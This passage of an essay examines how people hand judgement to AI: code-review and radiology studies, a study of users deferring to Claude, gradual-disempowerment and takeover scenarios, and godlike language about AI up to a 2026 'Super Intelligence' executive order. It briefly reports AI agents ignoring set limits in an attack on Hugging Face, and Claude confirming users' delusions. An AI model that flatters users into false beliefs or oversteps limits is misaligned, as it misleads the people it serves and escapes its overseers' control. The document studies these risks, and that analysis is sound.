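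Automation bias doesn't fully explain what happened at this company either. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and people wrote about 9 per cent more comments on them. Reviewers seem to have been short of time for everything, rather than simply trusting the AI. Late in the period, managers also chose to let automated reviewers approve some changes on their own. Conditions at the company were unusually favourable for AI tools, with no limit on spending, and one company's record can't show how common the pattern is.

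*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a broader but less detailed picture, using public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, a similar share to early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

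*On Autopilot?* (2026), another analysis of open-source projects, found that most changes people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Among the changes made with AI, those from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the opposite of what one would expect from a careful project.

### Who takes the blame

When the benefits office wrongly cuts off a claimant, the record will show that a caseworker clicked "confirm", but probably not that she had four minutes to decide, or who thought that was enough time.

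In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named the concept after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, although she had little control over it. This protects the system and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes. Elish argues that automation contributed to those mistakes, because it left the crew little practice flying by hand and then gave back control at the most confusing moment.

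Blame can also fall on the organization. The tribunal in the Air Canada case held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake. But no employee had approved the chatbot's answer, so there was no employee to blame instead. An office that requires a caseworker to click to approve every decision creates someone who can be blamed, whether or not it means to.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government, as the EU's oversight requirement also does. He found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. More seriously, he argues that the policies help to legitimise flawed systems. For example, a minister can answer worries about automated refusals by promising that a person will make every final decision, which makes it easier to buy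 a system that the public might otherwise have rejected.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and then give the public a say, all before adopting it. The benefits office could test its oversight by planting wrong drafts among real ones and counting how many the caseworkers catch at four minutes each. If they caught almost none, the office could hire more people, send fewer claims through the agent, or not buy it.

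Human reviewers can still be useful. The most experienced radiologists resisted many of the wrong suggestions, and a hospital that removed them would lose those corrections. Green's argument is strongest against rules that count a person's presence as a safeguard without requiring evidence of which errors the reviewer catches.

### What users hand over to Claude

Some people who use a chatbot at home also hand over their judgement, even though they have no quota to meet. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models rate and summarise the conversations instead of reading them directly.

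The study concerns users who come to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that isn't really theirs, or act against their own values. As an example of the third, someone who cares about a forest might ask Claude to write her comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position and she sends it anyway, her beliefs and values haven't changed, but her action doesn't express them.

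A transcript rarely shows what a person really values or what she did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly counted conversations with the *potential* for such harm and graded that potential as mild, moderate or severe. For example, the potential for false belief counts as severe when Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. The potential for borrowed values is severe when a user says she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance, and the potential for misaligned action is severe when a user leaves many decisions across her life to Claude.

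Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false belief, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). The other two kinds each had rates between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. If there were 100 million conversations a day, severe potential for false belief alone would appear in about 76,000 of them.

The risk also depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

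Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In about 0.048 per cent of conversations, a user adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018 per cent, users acted on Claude's guidance in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message may never come back to tell Claude.

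The study comes closest to godlike framing in what it calls authority projection, where users treat Claude as an authority over them. Telling Claude "you're the expert on this" counts as mild, and regularly telling it "you know better than me" counts as moderate. In severe cases the user treats Claude as a "sovereign or divine authority" and openly submits to it. Some users called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others asked it to command or punish them.

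Severe authority projection occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, was much more common, at about one in 300. Sharma and colleagues also sorted 539 conversations by the role the user gave Claude. The most common role was an expert, mentor or adviser. An owner or master was also fairly common, while spiritual roles, in which users addressed Claude as "goddess" or "Lord", were less common.

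In many of the 539, users made Claude call *them* master, and the classifier flagged these by mistake. Some of the rest were role-play. Treating someone as an authority also isn't harmful in itself, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, since patients do it with doctors all the time.

Conversations with stronger authority projection tended to have more potential for harm. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, authority projection and emotional attachment were most strongly linked to signs that the harm had happened. These are correlations, and they may partly reflect people who were already in trouble and looking for someone to tell them what to do.

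In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average where users had acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. A company that trained its model to maximise such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. In a test with prompts designed to elicit responses of this kind, one of Anthropic's training tools neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged them.

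In the rated conversations, potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Newer models may have contributed, but people may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

The study also covers only one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether someone gradually stops making her own decisions over a year. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the ratings, which were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time. The scale has only four levels, so a one-level difference could still confuse a moderate case with a severe one. The study is good evidence that some people give Claude a great deal of authority over their lives, but its exact rates are less reliable.

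### Would people trust a machine they thought infallible?

Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, expects deference like this to spread as AI improves. He argues that nobody checks a pocket calculator's answer when it multiplies two five-digit numbers, even if it cost a dollar and has no brand name. He expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to earn the same trust on nearly every subject. People would come to see it as all-knowing and incapable of error, whether or not it was, and would accept its decisions without question. Uyar calls the result a "technocratic theocracy".

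Uyar imagines an AI that has ended a world war and prevented a dozen others. By the time it names 100 people who it says must die for the good of future generations, nobody questions its ethics. Uyar asks what the public would think. In a similar example about a pandemic, he acknowledges that some people would accept the AI's decision and others would object.

Uyar's argument is a conjecture supported by analogies and thought experiments, with no data on how people respond to very reliable machines. The calculator is also a poor comparison. Trusting a calculator is reasonable because multiplication has a single right answer that anyone can check with a pencil. Nobody can check in that way whether a disability claimant deserves support, let alone whether 100 people should die. People might notice the difference and keep arguing about a machine's ethical judgments even if they trust its arithmetic.

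The evidence supports a less dramatic version of his worry. A few people treat Claude as divine, but users more often treat it as an expert or a mentor. The radiologists followed wrong suggestions after seeing as few as ten correct ones. If that is typical, people can stop judging for themselves without first deciding that a machine is infallible.

### Gradual disempowerment

Reviewers and users hand over decisions one at a time. If a whole society hands work and judgement to AI in this way, people could lose influence without any takeover, which is called gradual disempowerment. Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed the idea in 2025. They assume that AI will become more competitive than people in almost every role that keeps a society running, but not that any AI system plots against anyone.

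The process could start in the economy. A company that waits for a manager to decide loses business to rivals that let AI set prices and choose suppliers within seconds. So the company replaces some of its workers with AI, and later most of its managers, and each step makes business sense. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes the result as people losing both their jobs and their part in economic decisions, and eventually becoming irrelevant to the economy. They then have less to bargain with, because a strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers.

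Culture could change at the same time. AI systems would produce more of what people read, watch and listen to, and would provide more of their companionship. AI-made media would determine which songs and ideas spread, and some would spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. This could affect the economy and government too, because people judge both by what they want, and their wants would increasingly come from material that no person had made.

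Governments have long needed people to pay taxes and do the state's work, which gives citizens some power over them. If most revenue came from companies that employ almost nobody, and software did most of the administration, a government could more easily ignore its citizens, though it might still hold elections. Jedlička imagines the result as an effective bureaucracy run by AI, with no working means of democratic participation.

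The benefits office example shows how the three areas could reinforce each other without anyone wanting to take power away from claimants. The office lets most of its caseworkers go because the agent is cheaper. Other employers do the same, so more people claim support and the office needs the agent even more. The government pays for this support with taxes on AI companies, so ministers hesitate to restrict them. Claimants who object use an AI assistant to write their complaints, and the ministry uses another to summarise them.

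The change could also be slow enough to miss, because no single year would look like a turning point. If each year a government handed over to AI 15 per cent of the decisions that people still made, people would make about 20 per cent of the original decisions after ten years.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) explains why an institution that starts handing decisions to AI might not stop partway. An institution that sees human judgement as a costly bottleneck has a reason to bypass it. Each time it does, its staff get less practice, so their judgement gets worse and bypassing it again looks more reasonable. In the end, people keep their votes and official powers but no longer have the expertise to challenge a decision.

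Humanity has no central authority that could notice all this and correct it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) therefore defines humanity's control as people's collective ability to set and change the goals that determine their future. By this definition, humanity could lose control even if every company and ministry got exactly what it asked its AI systems for.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that people could start to lose control before AI works alone. People who use AI assistants may first outcompete those who don't. If the people using assistants often pass on judgements that aren't really their own, the values behind important work could change while people still appear to be doing it. The rates in the study are too low to show that this is happening, and few of the affected conversations concerned technical work.

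Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was speaking for himself, discussed a similar future in a Harvard lecture in autumn 2026. He thinks many people already expect human primacy to end but seldom say so, which he calls "the silent consensus". He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and manufacture goods better than people can, even people using AI. If human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have a strong reason to withdraw. The outcome might be pleasant, but people could end up like passengers in a very nice car, with no say in where it goes.

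According to Ball, some people who hold this view welcome the prospect, while others can't think of an alternative. Ball rejects the view because he thinks people have a claim to primacy, having built the civilisation that AI would be taking over. A citizen doesn't lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgement, and Ball sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change that. He doesn't rely on the argument that AI is a mere tool without real understanding, because he expects AI's progress to discredit it.

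One could object that people have no control to lose, because they don't control the world now. Even a majority of voters can't simply order a company to switch off a data centre. Ball accepts that no single "we" is in charge, but argues that no other species seriously competes with people for resources and this position is worth keeping. His claim about what other people silently believe is harder to assess, because he offers no survey and opinions that people keep to themselves leave little evidence.

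If he is right, though, expecting the outcome could help bring it about. Jedlička uses the example of a bank run, where customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, a minister who thinks AI will inevitably run the benefits system has little reason to pay for caseworkers who could take it over again.

### Can people take the decisions back?

Jedlička does not expect a quiet decline. His main objection to gradual scenarios is that they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process, such as people noticing what is happening to them, arguing about what it means and organising against it. He thinks scenarios such as Kulveit's treat the public as onlookers and rely on AI-assisted security forces to prevent any revolt.

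He gives several examples of people who did organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, so they may find it easier to organise than the machine-breakers did.

Jedlička also doubts that all countries would adopt AI in the same way and at the same speed. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both the economy and AI. If one country handed too many decisions to AI, others could see the results and choose differently. That makes a global and permanent loss of influence less likely.

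These are good reasons to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but they don't show that people would keep it. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also expects some people to defend AI because their incomes depend on it, and he thinks conflict between the two sides could itself become a major disruption. He describes how early choices can become hard to undo. The United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard.

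The post *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025) raises a different problem with the idea that institutions will adapt. When told how automation could weaken workers, people usually answer that the state will redistribute the money. When told how the state could stop needing its citizens, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will restrain it. Each answer relies on a part of society that would also weaken in the scenario. To meet this objection, someone who expects institutions to adapt would have to name at least one that would keep its power while the others lose theirs, and explain why.

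To keep control, people must also be able to take back the decisions they hand over without serious harm to themselves. Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, imagines that people spend a century letting AI run their transport, factories, power grids and homes, and that the AI then switches itself off without warning, leaving the world dark. Stock doesn't believe in such doomsday stories and tells this one to test how plausible they are. People in that position might still have an off switch, but they couldn't use it without destroying the systems that keep them alive.

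The most direct evidence for deciding between the two views would be a record of what organisations do after a delegated decision goes badly. If institutions adapt, many of them should take such decisions back, and this should be about as easy after ten years of automation as after two. If taking decisions back keeps getting slower and more expensive, or organisations respond to each failure by adding another layer of AI, that would support the gradual scenario. The software company's record fits the second pattern slightly better, because the company kept up with the extra work by letting more of it bypass human reviewers. But it had seen no sudden drop in quality that might have made it change course.

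Organisations could also test whether they can still do the work themselves. The benefits office could run without its agent for one week every year, and record how many claims its staff decided and how many of those decisions survived an appeal. If the results declined steadily, the office would know that it was losing the ability to take the work back, several years before it had to do so.

Testing the political part of the scenario requires comparing countries. If governments become less responsive to voters as they depend less on people's wages and work, the change should appear first in the most automated countries. Oil-rich states might offer an early comparison because they can also live on income that doesn't come from their citizens' wages, though they differ from other countries in many ways.

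*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost every realistic way of regaining their influence, so a long period of dependence isn't enough. This means that no evidence could show a loss was permanent while there was still time to prevent it. If a single country took back a large share of its decisions, that would be strong evidence that delegation can be reversed. Evidence that it can't be reversed can only build up slowly, as people try to take decisions back and fail, or don't try.

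## Who describes AI as a god, and what do they mean?

Some users in the Claude study addressed the assistant as "goddess" or "Lord". Scientists, investors and politicians have used similar terms for AI since the 1960s, mostly to describe machines that nobody had built yet. They have meant different things. Someone who predicts a godlike AI may want to worship it or want governments to stop it, and some of the people who talk this way sell AI.

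### From Wiener to "God-like AI"

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, published *God & Golem, Inc.* in 1964. He used religious stories to ask whether a maker can lose to the thing he has made, though he didn't think computers were divine. In the Book of Job and in *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the devil, whom he created, and Wiener wondered how that could be a real contest. He found a small-scale answer in a program that learned to play draughts. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written it, and with practice it beat Samuel.

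Wiener was also wary of the machines' admirers, whom he called gadget worshippers. He suspected some of them of wanting a machine to make decisions so that they wouldn't have to answer for the results. A manager who buys an AI agent to decide benefits claims so that nobody in the office is blamed for refusals would fit his description.

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That proviso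 contains the problem of corrigibility, because people would be asking the machine how to control it and would need some reason to believe the answer.

Good began his 1965 paper by saying that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In notes from 1998, quoted in James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), he suspected that "extinction" was a better word than "survival", because international competition would make a machine takeover impossible to prevent. He added that man would probably build "the deus ex machina in his own image".

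Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, took the religious idea literally. In 2017 he told *Wired* about Way of the Future, a church he had founded for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He asked what else you would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, though he didn't mean a god that causes hurricanes. He argued that people run the planet because they are cleverer than other animals, so a cleverer machine would end up running it instead, and people should prepare for a peaceful handover. He closed the church at the end of 2020 and said in 2023 that he was reviving it.

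Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, gave the phrase its current form, "God-like AI", in an essay for the *Financial Times* in April 2023. He thought the usual term, AGI (artificial general intelligence), failed to convey how much was at stake. He meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. The race to build it frightened him, and he wanted governments to confine the most dangerous research to one closely guarded facility. Two months later, the British government chose him to lead its new taskforce on AI safety.

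### What speakers mean today

Elon Musk has used the word "god" to predict what AI will become. At a *New York Times* event in November 2023, an interviewer asked him about lawsuits over AI companies' use of copyrighted work, and he replied that by the time courts decided them "we'll have Digital God". He was partly joking, but the joke depends on the idea that courts are too slow to matter, and courts are one way a society controls what companies build.

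Hogarth meant his phrase as a warning about a possible "force beyond our control or understanding", and he wanted people to act before anyone built it. Levandowski described the machine in the same way, but he expected people to lose control and wanted to prepare for it, whereas Hogarth wanted to prevent it.

Others promise a kind of salvation. The New Republic's *Adopt AI or Die?*, an August 2026 review by Jacob Bacharach, quotes Musk's prediction of "amazing abundance". Bacharach complains that the heads of AI companies alternate between promising this and predicting the end of the world. He has a point, although the two are consistent if a very powerful technology could turn out either way. I. J. Good believed each of them at different times.

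Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, came closest to a sales claim. He told the *Financial Times* in November 2023 that ChatGPT and the company's other services were only channels to its one real product, "magic intelligence in the sky". The phrase is pleasant but too vague to describe a product well. It gives the head of the benefits office nothing specific to ask about, such as how often a supplier's agent misreads handwritten letters.

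Critics use the same vocabulary to mock it. Bacharach writes that one of the best-known thought experiments about a godlike AI would be "fantastically silly stuff" if so many rich and powerful people didn't now seem convinced that a supremely powerful intelligence is about to emerge. He leaves open whether today's models are "nascent machine gods" or elaborate versions of the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hiding inside. The mockery is useful against inflated claims, but it can lead readers to think that a system that isn't a god must be harmless. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did damage regardless of how intelligent they were.

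It is often hard to tell which of these a speaker means. Musk sells AI, so his forecasts also advertise it, and warning that a product is enormously powerful can advertise it too. Readers can usually learn more about the speaker's meaning from what he or she asks people to do next than from the word "god".

### Developers who avoid religious language

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has objected to religious language about AI for years. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about AI's potential benefits, he criticised AI leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He thought it "dangerous to view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms". He preferred to write about "powerful AI", which he pictured as a country of geniuses in a data centre.

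Amodei also argued against the idea that AI would have unlimited power. Intelligence helps less when something else is slowing the work down. A brilliant researcher still has to wait for cells to grow, and a patient in a drug trial still takes months to get better or worse. Some problems lack data, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and institutions restrict what anyone may do. An AI a million times more intelligent would meet the same obstacles. It might find ways around some of them, but Amodei didn't expect it to do so all at once.

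He still forecast enormous change, and thought AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He also didn't avoid religious imagery entirely, since his title comes from a Richard Brautigan poem in which kindly machines watch over people and animals.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei rejected "quasi-religious" thinking about AI's dangers. He said some of the louder people who warned about AI in earlier years had called for extreme measures without evidence to justify them, and he expected such talk to provoke a backlash. Yet he takes the dangers seriously, and eight months later he called for the industry to slow down. He shows that someone can ask for strong controls on AI without calling it a god.

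The metaphor of a country of geniuses has problems too. It suggests that the main tools for controlling AI are those that governments use on foreign powers, which would be of little use to an office that wants to stop its AI agent from sending out wrong refusals.

### What divine traits imply about control

In *AI and the Metaphor of the Divine* (2023), the philosophers Bylieva and Nordmann examine four parts of the comparison between AI and God: creation, omniscience, mystery and theodicy. Each affects what people think they can control.

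In the creation story, people take God's role and make something in their own image, but the likeness is complete only when their creation becomes self-sufficient and rebels, as people did. Anyone who thinks of AI this way expects from the beginning that people will lose control of it. The July attack didn't fit that story, because although the agents ignored limits that people had set, METR's investigators thought they were mainly trying to learn how a scoring program worked. A developer who expected a rebellion might have been watching for the wrong signs.

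Bylieva and Nordmann connect omniscience, or knowing everything, with surveillance, since AI can analyse a constant flow of data about where people go and what they buy. They also note that "knowledge" used to require understanding why something happens, but now a successful prediction is often enough. For example, a benefits agent can predict well from the length of the doctors' letters without understanding anything about the claimant.

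If the agent really knew everything, checks and appeals would waste time, because a claimant who disagreed with a refusal would be wrong. One of the studies that Bylieva and Nordmann cite suggests why checking is still worthwhile. Pricing algorithms learned by trial and error to keep prices high and to punish any competitor that undercut them, although no one had instructed them to. Researchers found this out by examining what the algorithms did, but a shopkeeper who trusted such a system's knowledge of the market would never have noticed.

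People who believe an AI knows everything see no need to check its answers. If they find it mysterious, they can't check them, so they also end up relying on trust. Modern AI systems learn from data without explicit rules that a person can read, so even specialists often can't explain a particular answer. Many people also assume that a machine can't be wrong. When people are confident in AI systems but can't get an explanation from them, "all one can do is trust them", as Bylieva and Nordmann write.

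If nobody can check the agent's answers, nobody can know that it is always right. An office should be more careful with a system it can't see inside, as an airline is when it tests an engine part harder for the same reason. Opacity also prevents less checking than people tend to assume. The office can still test the agent by changing one fact at a time, or count how many refusals are overturned on appeal, without understanding the model. Bylieva and Nordmann themselves warn that attempts to make AI explain itself may only put a simple, friendly surface on a system that remains as obscure as before. Tests of what a system does are harder to fake in this way.

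Theodicy is the attempt to explain why evil exists if God is good and all-powerful. The traditional answers are that the evil is necessary, that it isn't really evil, or that people are to blame because they have free will. An office whose agent wrongly refuses a claim could give all three answers. It could say that some mistakes are unavoidable even in a system that makes fewer overall, that the agent relied on something in the file that the claimant can't see, or that the claimant filled in the form badly. Any of these might be true in a particular case, but an office that always accepts one of them will never repair the agent.

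Some designers hope to avoid the problem by making AI good as well as powerful. Bylieva and Nordmann object that people don't agree on a single morality, and that if people left it to AI to find a better one, they couldn't tell whether the AI was following it. They also cite Wiener's use of "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a father wishes for money and gets exactly what he asked for, as compensation for his son's death. They observe that in stories about a god that isn't entirely good, people survive only if the god isn't all-powerful either. A working off switch limits an AI's power in this way.

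Bylieva and Nordmann think that people who treat AI as all-knowing and let it choose the best course of action want to be relieved of responsibility. Wiener suspected something similar of the gadget worshippers. Bylieva and Nordmann suggest that people might become atheists or at least agnostics about AI, and think of it as an alien intelligence whose powers exceed ours in some ways but are far from all-knowing. Their evidence comes from philosophy, stories and earlier research, so it explains what the metaphor implies if someone takes it seriously, but not how many people do.

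### Wright's test and Thiel's Antichrist

Robert Wright, an American journalist who writes about evolution and religion, published *The God Test* in 2026. According to The New Republic, Wright presents advanced AI as an outcome of evolution, possibly a final one, in which a greater mind takes over from humanity or grows out of it. He admires Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Catholic priest and palaeontologist who believed that the universe was moving towards greater complexity and eventual unity. Wright sees great opportunity and great danger in the change.

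The two halves of this picture are in some tension. People can pass or fail a test, so it leaves them with choices. But if evolution has been heading towards a superior mind for billions of years, a law or a company's decision to stop a training run seems like a minor interruption. Someone could believe both, for instance if they thought the mind was certain to arrive but people could still affect how it treats them. On that view, society would not be able to exercise its third level of control, the decision whether to build such systems at all.

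Bacharach compares the book's argument to Pascal's wager, the claim that one should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is so great and the possible loss so small. He also discusses a version about AI that a user called Roko posted on the forum LessWrong in the 2010s. In Roko's story, a future AI is mostly benevolent but forever tortures the people who didn't help bring it into existence, so anyone who takes the story seriously has a reason to help build it.

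Denis Diderot replied to Pascal that an imam could make the same argument for a different religion, and a similar objection applies here. One can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes the people who did build it, and there is no obvious reason to think either story is likelier. If they are equally likely, the two threats cancel out and the wager provides no reason to choose either way. Ordinary arguments about risk avoid this problem because they rely on some evidence that one outcome is likelier than another. An infinite reward or punishment can't replace that evidence.

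Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data company Palantir, has used religious language against attempts to restrain technology. In lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, he described the Antichrist of the twenty-first century as "a luddite who wants to stop all science". He gave as examples Greta Thunberg, the climate campaigner, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Thiel argued that fear of a catastrophe could persuade people to accept a world government that promised peace and safety, and that such a government would become a permanent tyranny.

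In Thiel's account, the supernatural danger comes from the people who would control AI, not from AI itself, so almost any restraint looks like the first step towards something terrible. His underlying worry is serious. A body that could stop dangerous research everywhere would need to know what was going on everywhere, and it might abuse that power. This is a good objection to some proposals for global control, but it has little force against the measures that OpenAI introduced after July, and none against a benefits office that tests its agent before using it. Thiel also has a commercial interest in how strictly governments regulate AI, because Palantir sells them AI software.

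### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 the language became official policy in the United States. The executive order of 29 September, whose full text Hindustan Times published, replaces the term "artificial intelligence". According to the order, today's systems "far exceed" what the American scientists who named the field seventy years ago had in mind. They no longer only imitate parts of human intelligence but increasingly amplify human ingenuity, and the government's vocabulary should reflect the "limitless opportunities" they create. Agencies don't have to rewrite old regulations and contracts, but the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term in new documents.

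*'Super Intelligence'* by Croxton (2026), written a week before the order, points out that Trump was adopting an existing term. Researchers had used it for decades for machines much cleverer than people, usually while worrying about how to control them. Trump's use of the term keeps the suggestion of great power but not the worry. According to Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'*, he first proposed the name to allay AI industry leaders' concerns about the risks, and he has argued that tighter restrictions could hold AI back. The order has no equivalent of the condition Good put on his ultraintelligent machine, or of Hogarth's wish to keep godlike AI locked away.

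The change also removes "artificial", the only word in the old name that marked AI as something people make. That may not matter much, since the order is full of praise for the American innovators who make it. The order also keeps the statutory definition, which refers to "human-defined objectives", as Counsel Stack's *Definitions* shows. American law therefore still describes Super Intelligence as working on goals that people give it, which fits poorly with the idea of a god.

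Accounts differ on how Trump chose a name for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump polled his followers on Truth Social, his social network, and that 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". Key4biz's *Trump*, an Italian report based on an article in *The Atlantic*, reports that "superior intelligence" won a poll in which "super intelligence" was not an option.

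The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to send the President a proposed legal definition that reflects the new capabilities. Kratsios also had to advise whether it should replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence and which other laws would need to change. No proposal had appeared publicly by early December, but the order only required Kratsios to send one to the President, so he may have met the deadline.

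Congress would have to agree to a new statutory definition, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. Some Democrats already have their own definition. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses people in most intellectual fields or can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The benefits agent counts as Super Intelligence under Trump's order, but the bill plainly isn't aimed at it. A voter who hears one politician promise to ban superintelligence and another praise the government's use of it could reasonably think both mean the same kind of system.

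On the day of the deadline, Trump criticised the Fox News host Shannon Bream for saying "artificial" and announced that Paul Atkins would soon make the new term mandatory. Atkins chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that the SEC could issue guidance or have its staff question companies that use the old term. A binding rule would probably require a formal process, including a cost analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech. William Birdthistle, a former head of an SEC division, told *The Atlantic* that he saw no legally credible way to mandate the term, according to Key4biz.

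Even without a rule, the term has spread through the government, and several departments have rewritten their websites. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the new body, announced on 4 October, also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (Newsroom America, 2026) includes an SEC statement that uses the new name. Steven Levine, Trump's nominee to the commission, said "AI" at his Senate hearing and immediately corrected himself. Musk has also adopted the term, and his company SpaceXAI is now called SpaceXSI.

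The reception has been worse outside the government. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* quotes the former Republican congressman Adam Kinzinger, who said he would "immediately disregard" anything said by a supporter of the phrase. *Reason* magazine reporter Billy Binion compared Trump to the progressives whom conservatives accuse of policing language. IBTimes UK's *Fox News Host Shannon Bream Defies Trump on Air* reports that Bream kept saying "artificial intelligence" the next day. She told a senator that "the questions are still the same" whatever one called it.

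Bream is right about the technology, since no system became more powerful or harder to stop on 29 September. But there is political pressure to use the new term. In October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who used the old one to be "THE ENEMY!". If the word becomes a test of loyalty, as *The Atlantic* suggests it might, officials may also become careful about what else they say about AI. A civil servant who has to call the benefits agent Super Intelligence in her report may find it more awkward to add that it can't read handwriting. This is a guess, and nobody has yet shown that it happens.

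### A comparison with China

Most of these speakers draw on Christianity or Judaism, so people elsewhere might talk about AI differently. One example is the Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan, who wrote the stories in *AI 2041* (2021). Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google in China, added an essay on the technology after each story.

In "The Golden Elephant", an Indian family joins an insurance scheme named after the god Ganesh. Its AI adjusts their premium to reward healthy and prudent behaviour. When the daughter becomes interested in a boy at school, the premium rises, because he is from a caste that others look down on and the system has learned to treat that as a risk. Despite the scheme's name, the AI has no godlike power. It influences the family through small changes to a bill that the parents want to keep low, and the daughter can ignore it if she is willing to let them pay more.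 This is much closer to the ordinary loss of control in offices and homes than to what Hogarth's essay describes.

Bing Song, who edited *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021), a collection of essays by Chinese philosophers, has suggested a broader reason for the difference. Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thinkers tend to see people as part of nature rather than above the rest of it. A more intelligent being would then challenge humanity's position less, and there would be less reason to imagine it as a new god. The Chinese name for AI, *rengong zhineng*, means roughly "intelligence made by human work" and lacks the suggestion of fakery that bothers Trump.

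None of this shows what Chinese people in general think. Chen set his story in Mumbai, wrote it with a technology investor and reached many of his readers in English. Song was summarising philosophers, and the engineers who build AI in China may not share their outlook. Some prominent Chinese scientists share the fears voiced in California. Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Outsiders also sometimes add the religious language themselves. Bylieva and Nordmann cite Dirk Helbing, a scientist in Zurich, who compared China's scoring of its citizens to the preparation of a Judgment Day.

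Chen, a novelist, shows well that there is another way to imagine AI. But finding out whether it is more common in China would require counting godlike language in comparable newspapers, speeches and company announcements in both countries.

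## What follows when AI is described as a creation?

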